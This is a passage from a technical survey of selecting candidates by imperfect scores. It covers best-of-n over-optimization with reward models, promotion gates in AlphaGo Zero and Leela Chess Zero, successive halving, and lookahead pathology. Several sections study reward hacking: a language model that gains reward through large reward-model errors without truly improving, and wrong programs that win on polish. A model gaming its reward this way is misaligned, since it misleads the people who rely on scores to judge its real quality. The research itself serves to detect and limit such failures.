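| Power-law error, largest for poor candidates | Falls to the minimum | Strong | Strong |

El-Mhamdi and Hoang warn that with a correlation of 0.9, selecting anything stricter than the top 49% may be counterproductive, and that safely selecting the top 1% requires a correlation of 0.99995. These figures describe roughly where stricter selection starts to backfire when the goal is bounded and the errors are long-tailed, so they shouldn't be used as a general rule. Their results for normal errors include no such limit. They also show that when the goal has a heavier tail than the error, the measure becomes more reliable at the top, because an exceptional score is then more likely to reflect exceptional quality than a large error.

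In one of their simulations, choosing the highest-scoring candidate gave a poor result even though the score correlated well with the goal. They scored 100,000 versions of a content recommender by estimated user satisfaction, using a measure that underestimated how much past recommendations change a user's tastes. Measured and true satisfaction had a correlation of 0.8, but the version with the highest measured satisfaction had a true satisfaction of 986, compared with 56,539 for the best version available.

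Majka and El-Mhamdi drop the assumption that errors are independent of the goal. If the two are jointly normal and the goal varies more than the error, selection still raises the goal without limit. This agrees with the last section's condition that the goal falls only if Cov(v, b) is below −Var(v), which can't happen when the error varies less than the goal. In their heavy-tailed example, candidates with low goal values tend to have larger errors, and selection drives the goal to its minimum.

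They report that lighter tails make this fall faster, but they compare the tails at the same score threshold. A best-of-n search selects a fraction of candidates instead, and at the same fraction the difference disappears. In their example, when n is large, the average goal among the top 1/n of candidates is about 1/n for any of the tails.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that a penalty on KL divergence may not protect a language model in training from heavy-tailed reward errors. The model can get an arbitrarily high reward with almost no divergence by very occasionally producing an answer with an enormous reward error, without its true performance improving on what it was before training. If the errors are light-tailed and independent of an unbounded true value, weakening the penalty raises true performance without limit. They obtain similar results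 for a search that keeps only candidates above a rising score threshold, which is closer to best-of-n.

They then examined two open reward models. The scores looked roughly normal in most tests, and a deliberate search for high-scoring text found nothing extreme, so they judged heavy-tailed errors unlikely in these models. That doesn't show that a large n is safe. One of the two, Starling 7B-alpha, is among the reward models that Gui and colleagues later found to be worse than random at picking programs. In their tests, the spread of the top scores didn't help predict failures. A searcher can't tell from the distribution of scores alone whether high-scoring answers are right or wrong, and needs labels to compare the upper tails of the two groups.

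### How often larger n does harm in practice

Gui and colleagues tested four open reward models on two sets of math questions, with 256 answers to each question from the language model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. When the reward models received both the question and the answer, none of the eight combinations of reward model and question set showed a statistically clear decline.

The one clear failure was on the harder set, MATH-500, in the case mentioned earlier where a reward model (Tulu-3 8B) was given only the answers, without the questions. Accuracy peaked at n = 4, then fell by 6.0 percentage points by n = 256 (95% interval 3.2 to 8.8). The input format may have caused much of this decline, because it put the answer where the reward model normally receives a user's message. When the words "[Question omitted]" replaced the missing question, the decline shrank to 0.8 points, within the margin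 of error, even though the model still had no question to grade against. A searcher can rule out this sort of error by checking that the evaluator receives its input in the format it was trained on.

In their wider test of 13 reward models, described earlier, only six of the 65 combinations failed, all on the programming task. In four of the six, limiting n gave a statistically clear improvement on held-out data:

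| Reward model | Best n | Loss by n = 32, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Eurus-7B | 2 | 5.9 |
| Nemotron-340B | 1 | 7.6 |
| Starling-7B | 1 | 16.5 |
| InternLM2-7B | 1 | 17.1 |

Only Eurus shows the rise and fall that Gao and colleagues described. With the other three, selecting from more than one answer made results worse, so the best n was 1, meaning a single random answer. An ordinary accuracy check would have identified all six failing models, since their rank accuracy on this task was between 0.39 and 0.54, where 0.5 is chance.

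Wrong programs with high scores tended to look more polished than other wrong programs. They were about 13% longer and more likely to include a description of the function. The failures also depended on which language model had written the programs. Eurus's top four programs were 13 points better than average when Llama 3 8B had written the candidates and 13 points worse when Claude 3 Haiku had. A limit on n chosen for one language model may therefore be wrong for another.

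Selection can also fail on tasks other than code when the reward model is weak and the number of candidates, n, is large. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) used a small reward model from the OpenAssistant project to choose among up to 512 answers by Llama 3.2 3B. On grade-school math, accuracy peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% by n = 512. On a set of difficult reasoning tasks, it fell from 17.3% to 1.7%.

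They report a similar rise and fall on grade-school math for a 1-billion-parameter Skywork reward model. Gui and colleagues tested the same reward model on questions from the same collection and found a decline of only 0.7 points by n = 256, which could be due to chance. The two studies used different language models to write the answers, which may explain why their results differ.

Best-of-n therefore can over-optimize, but it often doesn't. Gao and colleagues' early curves came from proxies that were often tiny and had been trained on limited data. With a decent reward model and n in the tens or low hundreds, the more common problem seems to be that extra candidates add very little.

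### Remedies and the data they need

| Remedy | What the searcher needs | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on n | Trusted labels for a pool of candidates | Can't beat the top of the calibration curve |
| Softer selection | The same labels, to set the softness | Can't beat the top of the calibration curve |
| Penalty for unusual answers | Unlabeled answers and the reward model's internal activity | Also penalizes good answers that are unusual |
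| Limit on rare answers | The language model's probability for each answer | Also restrains the choice of rare good answers |
| Ensemble | Several reward models with different errors | Shared errors remain |

The simplest remedy is to estimate V(n) from labeled pools and use the n where it is highest. Gui and colleagues tested this by using half of each task's data to choose a cap on n, which they set only if the top four answers in that half were worse than average. On the other half, the cap improved accuracy by 9.2 points in the six failing combinations and by 0.85 points over all 65.

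Softer selection uses all n candidates but doesn't always take the top one. Khalaf and colleagues study a version that picks each answer with probability proportional to e^(λ × score). When λ is zero the choice is random, and a very large λ gives ordinary best-of-n. They also propose setting n to one plus a random draw from a Poisson distribution, which leaves a single parameter to set. Their tuning method uses examples with both proxy and true scores to find the best setting.

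In Gui and colleagues' comparison, a soft rule based on ranks did about as well as the cap, gaining 9.2 points in the failing combinations and 0.68 overall. The similarity is unsurprising because all rules that use only the scores average the same calibration curve with different weights, so none can exceed its highest point. If the curve is flat or falling everywhere, softening the rule cannot make the score useful.

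Going beyond that limit requires information that the score does not contain. Yu and colleagues lower the scores of answers unlike those the language model usually writes, on the theory that a reward model is least reliable on such answers. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal activity on ordinary answers. The network's prediction error is large on unfamiliar answers, so they subtract a multiple of this error from the score.

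With the penalty, accuracy on grade-school math peaked at 82.6% and was still 81.1% at n = 512, almost ten points higher than without it. Training the network requires no labels, but choosing the strength of the penalty does, and a weak setting gave only 72.5% at n = 512. The method worked less well on the difficult reasoning tasks, where accuracy still fell from 18.5% to 11.0%. Selecting by the penalty alone, without the reward model's score, gave 22.1%, so on these tasks it was better to drop the reward model than to add a penalty to it.

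In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) prove that best-of-n gets worse past some n, under conditions that allow the reward model's errors to concentrate on answers the language model rarely writes. Their own method limits how strongly the search can favor such answers. It accepts or rejects candidates at random, with probabilities that depend on the score and that limit. With the limit fixed, drawing more candidates does not cause over-optimization.

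They also prove a lower bound on the loss. Suppose the language model writes the ideal answer with probability p, and the reward model's typical (root-mean-square) error is ε. In the worst case, any method that relies on this reward model loses at least ε/(4√p) on average. If p is 1% and ε is 0.05, the loss is at least 0.125. Rare good answers are therefore harder to find safely than common ones, whatever the selection rule. Yu and colleagues object that Huang and colleagues' method is too cautious in practice because it restrains all unusual answers equally, including those that the reward model scores correctly.

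An ensemble scores each answer with several reward models and uses the average, or a more cautious summary such as the lowest score. Gui and colleagues cite evidence that ensembles reduce over-optimization in some settings. Averaging reduces only the errors that differ between models. If half the variance of each model's error is common to all the models, averaging can at most halve the variance, however many models are used, which cuts the standard deviation by 29%. Reward models trained on the same preference data may all give too high a score to the same polished but wrong program.

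### What a finite pool cannot show

With 100 labeled answers per prompt, a searcher can estimate V(n) up to n = 100 but can't establish that a larger n is safe, even if the estimate is still rising at 100 and the sample of prompts is very large.

Suppose the top 0.01% of answers by score are exploits and all wrong. With n = 100 candidates, the winner is one of them only 1% of the time, so they lower accuracy by at most a percentage point. The winner is an exploit 63% of the time at n = 10,000 and 95% of the time at n = 30,000. In general, a fault confined to the top fraction δ of scores affects at most 1 − (1 − δ)^n of the winners, which is negligible until n approaches 1/δ. Gui and colleagues prove that for any pool size and any calibration curve, there is another curve that gives almost the same results up to that size, but under which selection eventually does no better than a random pick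 as the pool grows.

Gao and colleagues extrapolated successfully from n = 1,000 to n = 60,000, so a fitted curve can stay accurate well beyond its data. But their formula already included a decline that they had observed, and their answers came from one family of language models. Such a curve would not reflect an exploit that no candidate had yet found.

A searcher who wants a larger n should therefore label a sample of winners at that n, as described earlier. The possible benefit of a larger n is often modest, because going from 100 candidates to 1,000 raises the gain by only 29% even without a decline.

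## Setting the rule for promotion

When scores are imperfect, any promotion rule will advance some poor candidates and reject some good ones.

| Rule | What it promotes | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold | Every candidate above a set score | Promotes too many candidates, or none, when scores shift |
| Top-k | The k highest scorers | Fills all k places even in a poor round |
| Knockout tournament | The winner of a series of comparisons | Can lose the best candidate through one wrong comparison |
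| Probabilistic selection | A random choice that favors high scores | Sometimes passes over the top scorer when it really is the best |
| Staged testing | The survivors of increasingly accurate tests | Can't recover a good candidate that an early test rejected |

Suppose a search promotes the top ten of 100 candidates, using a score that has a correlation of 0.5 with the target. About three of those ten will be among the ten best by true value, so about seven of the best ten will lose their places to weaker candidates. *The Price of Local Fairness in Multistage Selection* (2019) proves that when the number of places is fixed, promoting weaker candidates and missing good ones rise and fall together. If the search instead promotes every candidate above a threshold score, the searcher can lower the threshold to miss fewer good candidates, but will also accept more poor ones.

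If the best of eight candidates in a knockout wins each match 80% of the time, it wins all three rounds only 51% of the time. Probabilistic selection gives up some immediate gain to keep more variety for later rounds.

*Analytical Queries for Unstructured Data* (2025) describes a threshold rule with two cutoffs, in which candidates above the upper cutoff pass without further checks. The searcher can then use trusted evaluations on the uncertain candidates between the cutoffs. This saves effort when errors are ordinary noise, but it is risky in a search that produces exploits, because exploits tend to have the highest scores.

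### AlphaGo Zero's gate

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) introduced AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go by playing against itself. The best network so far played the games, and training on them produced a new version, or checkpoint, every 1,000 steps. Each checkpoint played 400 games against the best network and replaced it only if it won more than 55% of them. Silver and colleagues set the threshold above 50% "to avoid selecting on noise alone".

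If two networks are equally strong, the number of wins in 400 games has a mean of 200 and a standard deviation of 10. Passing takes at least 221 wins, about two standard deviations above the mean, so an equally strong network passes about 2% of the time. A network that truly wins 55% of its games passes about half the time. KataGo, a later Go program described in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019), required only 100 wins in 200 games.

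| True win rate of the new network | Passes AlphaGo Zero's gate | Passes KataGo's gate |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | Under 0.01% | 9% |
| 50% | 2% | 53% |
| 52% | 11% | 74% |
| 55% | 48% | 93% |
| 60% | 98% | Over 99% |

AlphaGo Zero's gate almost completely prevented a weaker network from generating the training games. The gate's matches took little computing. The three-day run had about 700 checkpoints, so testing all of them would take 280,000 games, about 6% of the 4.9 million played for training.

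The larger drawback was delay. Suppose each checkpoint is 10 points stronger than the last on the Elo scale, where a 35-point advantage means winning 55% of games. The gate will reject most of the early ones, and on average a promotion will take between three and four checkpoints. Until then, a network weaker than the latest one keeps generating the training data.

AlphaZero, the successor that also played chess and shogi, had no gate. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes updating one network continually "rather than waiting for an iteration to complete". The paper doesn't report an experiment that isolates this change, so AlphaZero's success shows that a gate is unnecessary but not that removing it helped.

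### How strict a gate should be

The developers of Leela Chess Zero, a volunteer project modeled on AlphaZero, argued about this in 2018. In *Promoting up to -50 ELO matches now*, Gary Linscott announced that the project would promote any new network unless it tested more than 50 Elo points weaker than the current one. When a user objected that a network measured at −18 had just passed, another participant replied that the difference was within the noise. Supporters also argued that a temporary loss of strength could help training escape a dead end, and that the 50-point limit would still catch networks damaged by a bug.

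When critics pointed to dips in the project's progress chart, Michel Van den Bergh answered that the chart was unreliable, partly because the same matches decided promotions and measured progress. As described earlier, a winner's score tends to overstate its strength, so promoting only winners would look like steady improvement even if all the networks were equally strong. Measuring progress with separate games avoids this.

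Van den Bergh also noted that the best cutoff depends on how often new networks are better or worse. Suppose new checkpoints are on average 10 Elo stronger than the current network, with a standard deviation of 15, and a 400-game match measures the difference with a standard error of about 17. The shrinkage formula then gives a positive expected change whenever the match result is above −13 Elo, a win rate of about 48%. If new checkpoints were on average 10 Elo weaker, the cutoff would be about 52%. A 55% cutoff would maximize the expected strength of the next network only if new checkpoints were on average about 26 Elo weaker.

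This calculation favors a loose gate when most proposed changes are improvements, as in training, and a strict one when most are harmful. It leaves out rare disasters, which a loose gate can still catch, and the possibility that further training will repair a weak network. Loose rules may also have side benefits. *SAI* (2019), on another self-taught Go program, describes promoting the best of ten checkpoints in each generation, even if none beat the previous network. The researchers could not tell whether this improved learning, but it seemed to make strength fluctuate less.

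*Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (Braun, 2026) uses no gate for routine updates but tests a larger network before it replaces a smaller one. The original test compared training losses, which measure how well each network fits stored games. The larger network had a lower loss because it had trained longer on those games, so the gate promoted it even though it was about 270 Elo weaker and would score only about 17% against the network it replaced. A stricter loss threshold would not have made the gate reliable, because a lower loss on stored games did not reliably indicate stronger play. Braun now requires the larger network to score at least 48% in two consecutive matches.

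Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, compared promotion rules in a search where a language model proposed up to eight changes per round to a program that classifies land by forest type. Each rule had 30 runs of 200 rounds and reused the same test examples within a run. Sun and colleagues counted a promotion as false if it brought no improvement on 50,000 separate examples. These are the results with 2,000 test examples:

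| Rule | Promotions per run | False promotions in 30 runs | Final gain, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promote the largest measured gain | 13.0 | 75 | 7.04 |
| Require significance at the 5% level | 6.4 | 4 | 6.45 |
| Divide the 5% among all possible comparisons | 1.3 | 0 | 2.35 |
| REUSE, the researchers' method | 3.2 | 0 | 7.02 |

REUSE also limits the chance of any false promotion in a run to a chosen level, but it divides that allowance unevenly, according to the round and the number of earlier promotions. It shows the proposing model only which candidate won, not the scores.

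Nearly a fifth of the simplest rule's promotions were false, yet its final gain matched that of REUSE. Most of the false promotions must therefore have done little harm, or later rounds made up for it. Dividing the 5% evenly was safe but blocked most real improvements. With 10,000 test examples, the even division gained 6.90 points, much more than before, because real improvements were easier to detect. Strict control of false promotions is most useful when each promotion must be defensible or a bad one would be hard to reverse, but a search may do as well without it if only the quality of the final program matters.

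### Shortlisting with a cheap score

A search can use a quick score to choose a shortlist and an exact evaluation to choose the winner from it. Suppose there are 100 candidates, the quick score has a correlation of 0.5 with the target, and the searcher evaluates the top ten exactly. Taking the top scorer without further tests would gain 1.25 standard deviations of true value, as the gain formula predicts, and evaluating all 100 exactly would gain 2.51.

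The top ten have approximate scores that average 1.73 standard deviations above the mean, so their true values average half that, or 0.87. Their true values still vary, with a standard deviation of about 0.89, because the approximate score explains only a quarter of the variance. The best of ten normal draws is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so choosing the best of the ten adds about 1.37. The expected result is about 2.24, which is 89% of the gain from evaluating every candidate exactly, with a tenth as many exact evaluations.

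| Correlation of the cheap score | Cheap score alone | Shortlist of ten, then exact evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.54 |
| 0.3 | 0.75 | 2.00 |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 2.24 |
| 0.7 | 1.76 | 2.41 |
| 0.9 | 2.26 | 2.50 |

These figures assume normal distributions and can be checked by simulation. For each of 100 candidates, the program draws two independent standard normal numbers, v and e, and sets the score to rv + √(1 − r²) × e, where r is the correlation. It records the highest v among the ten highest-scoring candidates, then averages that value over several thousand repetitions. The same program can draw v from the searcher's own trusted labels instead.

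The first few exact evaluations add the most. At a correlation of 0.5, a shortlist of five gives about 2.0, ten gives 2.2 and twenty gives 2.4. Even a weak score is good enough for choosing a shortlist, since a score with a correlation of 0.3 followed by ten exact evaluations beats a score with a correlation of 0.7 used alone.

At a correlation of 0.5, the shortlist omits the best of the 100 candidates about half the time. The average loss is small because the best candidate on the shortlist is usually almost as good. The loss would be much larger if one candidate were far better than the rest, as when only one program in a hundred works.

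The candidates with the highest expected values don't always make the best shortlist. Suppose a shortlist has two places, and there are two safe candidates certain to be worth 6 and two risky ones that are each worth 10 or 0 with equal probability. The safe candidates have higher expected values, but the best of that pair is always worth 6. The best of the risky pair is worth 7.5 on average. The best of one safe and one risky candidate is worth 8 on average, because the safe one is still worth 6 when the risky one is worth 0. *Hitting the High Notes* (2020) discusses ranking each candidate by the expected best of k draws from its own distribution, where k is the number of places. The expected value of the best candidate on the resulting shortlist is provably within a constant factor of the highest achievable.

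### Successive halving and ASHA

When the candidates are training runs, the low-compute score can be a result from early in training. Successive halving trains every run briefly, keeps the best fraction, trains those longer, and repeats. *A System for Massively Parallel Hyperparameter Tuning* (Li, Jamieson and colleagues, 2018) gives an example in which nine runs train for one unit each, the best three train to three units, and the best of those trains to nine. If each stage restarts training from scratch, the total is 27 units, compared with 81 for training all nine runs fully.

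Each stage, or rung, has to wait for its slowest run. Li and colleagues remove this wait with an asynchronous version, ASHA, which promotes a run as soon as it is in the top third (or another chosen fraction) of the results so far. If no run qualifies, a free machine starts a new run.

ASHA therefore promotes some runs that later results would have excluded. With a fraction of one third, it promotes the best of the first three results, and there is a 30% chance that all three lie outside the true top third. The cutoff changes less as results accumulate. Li and colleagues estimate that about √n of n runs in the first rung are promoted wrongly, which is around 10 runs out of 100 but only 100 out of 10,000. The argument is informal, and it is weaker for later rungs, whose runs have already been selected.

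Writers disagree about how much wrong promotions matter. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) describes their effect as modest, partly because runs tend to keep a similar order from one rung to the next. *Hyper-Tune* (2022) warns that they can waste a lot of training, and delays promotions until more results are in. Since the share of wrong promotions falls as a rung fills, delaying promotions helps most in a small search.

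When learning curves cross, an early cut can remove the better run even if every measurement is exact. For example, if one run goes from 70% accuracy to 80% and another from 60% to 90%, an early cut will remove the second. In *LCDB 1.1*, Yan, Mohr and Viering (2025) studied how accuracy changes with the amount of training data and found that about 14% of curves either got worse at some point with more data or failed to show steadily diminishing returns. They then ran successive halving on two groups of five learning algorithms. It almost always picked the best algorithm or the runner-up in the group whose curves rarely crossed, but did so less often in the group whose curves crossed frequently.

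One remedy is to make the first cut later. In the nine-run example, training every run for three units before the first cut raises the total from 27 units to 54. *Hyperband*, a 2016 method, runs several versions of successive halving with different starting amounts of training, so the searcher needn't know in advance how early a cut is safe.

Another remedy is to predict where each learning curve will end. *Successive Halving with Learning Curve Prediction via Latent Kronecker Gaussian Processes* (Lin, Mayoraz and colleagues, 2025) tested this on a large task of predicting which links people click. The predictions gave competitive results, but giving ordinary successive halving more compute was a better use of resources, because the predictor first needed some complete training runs to learn from. Reusing curves from earlier searches could make those runs unnecessary.

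A rule made for one task can stop runs even earlier. *Early-Stopping Thresholds for ES-HyperNEAT* (2026) examines a method that evolves neural networks, in this case to recognize handwritten digits. Almost every run either showed some learning by the third generation or never did, so a fixed threshold at that point could remove the failures. The threshold used 64% less computation than Hyperband and gave a higher average result, but Hyperband found a slightly better best network. If a search uses only its best network, the best result matters more than the average, and the threshold may discard that network if it is one of the few that start learning late.

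### The lucky incumbent

The simplest evolutionary search keeps one candidate, called the incumbent. In each round, the search creates a variant of the incumbent and keeps the variant instead if it scores at least as well. If the search stores the incumbent's score and never re-evaluates the incumbent, one lucky evaluation can block better candidates for a long time.

Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 1 and an incumbent with a true value of 0 happened to score 2. A variant with a true value of 0.5 will beat that stored score only 7% of the time. If the search re-evaluates the incumbent for each comparison, the variant wins 64% of the time, but a worse variant, with a true value of −0.5, also wins 36% of the time, up from under 1%. Re-evaluation stops one lucky score from protecting the incumbent, but in any round the incumbent may now get an unlucky score and lose to a worse variant.

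That second effect can be much worse, as experiments in *Evolutionary Algorithms Are Significantly More Robust to Noise When They Ignore It* (2024) show. The test problem was LeadingOnes, where the score is the number of consecutive ones at the start of a string of ones and zeros. Noise sometimes altered the string before the evaluator scored it. At the higher noise levels tested, the search without re-evaluation still took about 0.86n² evaluations for a string of length n, while the search with re-evaluation did very poorly.

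The direction of the errors probably explains much of this result. Changing one random bit in a good string is likely to break its run of ones, and only a change to the first zero can lengthen it. Most errors therefore make a good string look worse, so few incumbents have inflated scores, and re-evaluating them mainly adds chances to lose good ones. Where overestimates are as common as underestimates, averaging all the incumbent's evaluations is safer than either policy, because one bad result can't easily displace it.

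Averaging repeated scores on the same test cases won't help if the incumbent happens to suit those cases. Scoring both the incumbent and the challenger on fresh cases exposes this kind of luck. In Sun and colleagues' experiment, the simplest rule's final gain was 0.43 points larger when measured on the 2,000 reused examples than on the separate ones.

### Deciding which candidates to evaluate again

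Evaluating every candidate the same number of times wastes many evaluations on candidates that are clearly worse. If two candidates' true values differ by one standard deviation of the noise, about six evaluations of each will put them in the right order 95% of the time. If they differ by a tenth as much, each needs about 540, because the number needed grows with the inverse square of the gap.

Ranking-and-selection methods give most repeat evaluations to the candidates that score close to the leader. A standard rule, optimal computing budget allocation, gives each challenger repeats in proportion to (noise / gap)², where the gap is the difference between its average score and the leader's. Three equally noisy challengers with gaps of 0.1, 0.5 and 1 get repeats in the ratio 100 to 4 to 1, and the leader gets about as many as its closest rival. The gaps are unknown at the start, so the method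 evaluates every candidate a few times, estimates the gaps, and updates the allocation as results arrive.

Successive halving can also allocate repeat evaluations instead of training time. Splitting 256 evaluations evenly among 16 candidates gives each one 16. If the search instead halves the field after every 64 evaluations, each candidate gets 4 in the first stage, and the survivors get 8, 16 and 32 each in the next three. The two finalists then have 60 each, if the search keeps the earlier results.

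Searches often run evaluations in parallel batches, and if a batch spans two stages, the search could promote a candidate too soon. *A Batch Sequential Halving Algorithm without Performance Degradation* (2024) proves that batching doesn't change the result if there are enough batches. With 16 candidates and batches of eight, 16 batches are enough, and the example above has 32.

Knowledge from earlier searches can reduce the number of repeats further. *Provably Reduced Sample Cost in Prior-Guided Hyperparameter Optimization* (2026) analyzes a version of successive halving that combines each candidate's scores with a prior estimate of its value before deciding which to eliminate. The paper's bound on the average chance of a serious mistake shrinks as the prior separates the best candidate more clearly from the others. That average assumes the prior is accurate. If the prior estimate for an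 unusual candidate is too low, the search may eliminate that candidate before running enough evaluations to correct the estimate.

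## Scoring partial solutions and the parents of later candidates

Many searches promote a candidate for what it will lead to. A chess program looks for positions from which it can win, and a search that builds proofs step by step looks for partial proofs it can complete. The target is a candidate's *future value*, the expected quality of the final result if the search continues from that candidate. Scores, however, usually measure something the candidate already has.

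| Candidate | What a score often measures | Future value |
|---|---|---|
| Chess position | Pieces left on each side | Result of the game with good play |
| Half-written proof | Correctness of the steps so far | Chance that the prover finishes it |
| Program that will be edited | Tests it passes today | Quality of the best program descended from it |
| Breeding animal | Its own yield or growth | Performance of its offspring |

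A partial solution's score can differ widely from its value as a starting point for further work. A chess player who gives up a queen to force checkmate is behind on pieces but winning. Every line of a half-written proof can be correct even though the approach can't prove the theorem. A program that passes fewer tests than its rival may still be the better parent if its code is easier to extend.

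Future value also depends on the rest of the search. A partial proof is worth more if the prover is strong enough to finish it, and a program that needs ten rounds of repair is worth little if only one round is left. If the search keeps only its best final candidate, the spread of scores among a parent's offspring matters as well as the average. Suppose the edited versions of one program have a mean score of 50 and a standard deviation of 2, while those of another have a mean of 48 and a standard deviation of 5. The best of ten versions will score about 53 from the first parent and 56 from the second.

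Breeders face a corresponding gap between an animal's own performance and its breeding value. At a heritability of 0.3, the correlation between the two is only 0.55. Breeders can also judge an animal by its offspring, but they have to wait for the offspring to grow up. At this heritability, the records of five offspring, each with a different second parent, are about as informative as the animal's own record, and fifty raise the correlation to 0.90.

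A searcher can evaluate a partial solution by completing it several times and counting the successes. This can serve as the trusted evaluation when building a calibration curve, but it is noisy. If half of all completions succeed, an estimate of the success rate from eight completions has a standard error of 18 percentage points.

### When looking further ahead gives worse moves

Game programs often estimate future value by minimax search. The program looks a fixed number of moves ahead, scores the positions it reaches, and works backward, assuming each side picks its best move. Looking further ahead was a key reason chess programs such as Deep Blue succeeded. But *Pathology on Game Trees* (Nau, 1980) described an infinite class of game trees on which deeper search makes decisions "more and more random". Researchers call this lookahead pathology.

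This happens because working backward can multiply errors. In a game where players have a choice of two moves each turn and every position is either won or lost for the player to move, a position is lost only if both moves lead to positions that the opponent wins. Misreading either of those positions makes the lost position look won, so a lost position has about twice the error rate of the positions below it. The error rate for won positions falls as the search works backward, but not by enough to compensate.

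Suppose 61.8% of positions are wins for the player to move, the share that stays constant from level to level in this game, and that positions at the same depth are independent. If the evaluator misreads 10% of positions, the error rate after working backward is:

| Moves looked ahead | Positions misjudged |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10% |
| 2 | 14% |
| 4 | 19% |
| 6 | 25% |
| 8 | 32% |

Calling every position a win would be wrong 38% of the time, so at eight moves most of the evaluator's information is lost. Nau later proved that for evaluation functions with certain properties, pathology occurs on any game tree with enough moves per turn.

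Real games mostly avoid this pathology because they don't fit the example's assumptions. In *When is it better not to look ahead?*, Nau, Luštrek and colleagues (2010) traced pathology to three conditions: many moves per turn, little similarity between neighboring positions, and an evaluator with few distinct scores. In chess, a player who is a queen ahead is usually still ahead a few moves later, so neighboring positions tend to share an outcome. Chess programs also use finely graded scores. *Pathology in Heuristic Search* (2008) explains why that helps. Each backward step discards the most extreme scores, so an evaluator with few distinct values soon has only two left, and more moves per turn speed up the loss. A model with real-valued positions showed no pathology. However, Nau and colleagues did find pathology in some parts of chess and some variants of the board game Kalah.

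Monte Carlo tree search, the family of methods behind AlphaGo, grows its tree one position at a time, favoring moves with good average results and adding a bonus for moves it has rarely tried. It scores a move by averaging the evaluations of all the positions it has reached through that move. With unlimited search, the standard version finds the best move. But *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Nguyen and Ramanujan, 2022) showed that a limited increase in search can make its choices worse, even if its evaluator scores every position correctly.

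They invented games in which a player with a won position always has one move that keeps the win, while each other move loses it with a fixed probability, the *critical rate*. Suppose the critical rate is 1 and each turn offers two moves, one winning and one losing. Immediately afterwards, the share of positions that are won for the player is 100 percentage points higher for the winning move than for the losing one. One move later the difference is 50 points, then 25, and so on, halving each time. If the search explores evenly, most of the positions it averages are many moves ahead, where the two moves look almost the same. Small chance differences in the positions it visited can then decide which move it chooses.

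Their proof requires a very large exploration bonus. For a search of 1,000 positions, the constant that multiplies the bonus must be at least about 8,500, whereas values around 1 are common. But in simulations, pathology appeared with much smaller constants. Nguyen and Ramanujan generated 500 games for each setting and searched between 10 and 100,000 positions. With a critical rate of 1, more search led to worse decisions at every setting tested. At 0.9, this happened mainly with many moves per turn and heavy exploration, and at 0.5 it almost never happened.

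They also estimated critical rates in chess using Stockfish, a strong engine, and found rates above 0.9 in 40% to 50% of sampled positions. Pathology in chess is therefore conceivable, but they did not demonstrate it, and the critical rate varies between chess positions while their games hold it fixed. They recommend plotting decision accuracy against search effort before relying on a larger search, which requires a set of test positions with known best moves.

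### A proposed limit on beam search

Language models can also search over partial solutions. In *beam search*, the model writes several possible next steps for each of several partial solutions (the beam), scores the results, and keeps the best ones. In *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026) derive a limit on how many candidates such a search should compare at each step.

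Their model has one right candidate among n. The other n − 1 are all worse by the same gap Δ, and every score has independent normal noise with standard deviation σ. The luckiest wrong candidate scores about σ√(2 log(n − 1)) above its true quality. Once this exceeds Δ, it outscores the right candidate on average. Solving for n gives the proposed limit:

1 + exp(Δ² / 2σ²).

A beam of k partial solutions with k next steps each produces k² candidates, so the widest useful beam is the square root of the limit, rounded down. The last two columns of the table give the chance, under the same assumptions, that the top-scoring candidate is the right one.

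| Gap divided by noise | Limit on candidates | Widest beam | Top scorer right, 16 candidates | Top scorer right, 100 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.6 | 1 | 26% | 8% |
| 2 | 8.4 | 2 | 59% | 32% |
| 3 | 91 | 9 | 87% | 68% |

A random pick would be right 6% of the time from 16 candidates and 1% from 100. Selection still helps far beyond the formula's limit. At a ratio of 1, with almost 40 times that many candidates, the top scorer is right eight times as often as a random pick. It can never be right less often than a random pick, because all n candidates would be equally likely to win if the gap were zero, and a positive gap can only improve the right one's chances.

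Accuracy falls between 16 and 100 candidates because the model allows only one correct candidate in a pool of any size. If a language model writes correct steps at a constant rate, though, a larger pool contains more of them. With independent normal errors of equal size, a larger pool also never lowers the winner's expected value, as the results on error tails showed. Picking at random among the next steps is equivalent to writing only one, so noise of this kind can't make selection at a step worse than no selection.

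Yet Dalal and colleagues measured losses. They tested three language models on 5,975 questions in ten subjects, with beams of one to four partial solutions and up to 24 steps. One scorer was *perplexity*, which measures how surprising the model finds a text, with less surprising text getting the better score. The other was a *process reward model*, which is trained to judge individual steps. These are the changes in accuracy, in percentage points, from a single sample to a beam of four:

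| Language model | Perplexity | Process reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | +0.1 | +3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −5.4 | +6.2 |
| Mistral 7B | −3.9 | +8.9 |

If the errors at the two beam widths are independent, the gains are about twice their standard errors and the two losses are less than one and a half times theirs. All the runs used the same questions, so a paired comparison might be more decisive. The contrast between scorers is consistent across the three models and is good evidence that the scorer matters more than the beam width.

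The work by Dalal and colleagues is weaker evidence for the formula because they did not measure the gap or the noise. They inferred from the accuracy results that the limit is about 2 for perplexity and at least 16 for the process reward model, so those results can't also confirm the limit. If the losses are real, independent noise does not explain them.

Perplexity can be systematically mismatched with correctness because a language model assigns low perplexity to generic or repetitive text, whether or not the reasoning is right. If wrong steps tend to be more predictable than right ones, selecting for low perplexity will favor the wrong ones throughout the search. Dalal and colleagues also calculated perplexity over the whole text, including the question and all earlier steps. Two continuations of the same beginning share most of that text, so their scores partly reflect the old steps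 and depend less on the new one.

They also report that on 25 biology questions that a single sample got right and the beam got wrong, the beam's solution had the better perplexity. Selecting for perplexity would produce this pattern whatever caused the error. In 44% of 2,770 selections, the top two scores were less than 0.1 apart, which they interpret as near-random choice. Averaging over mostly identical text would also tend to produce small differences.

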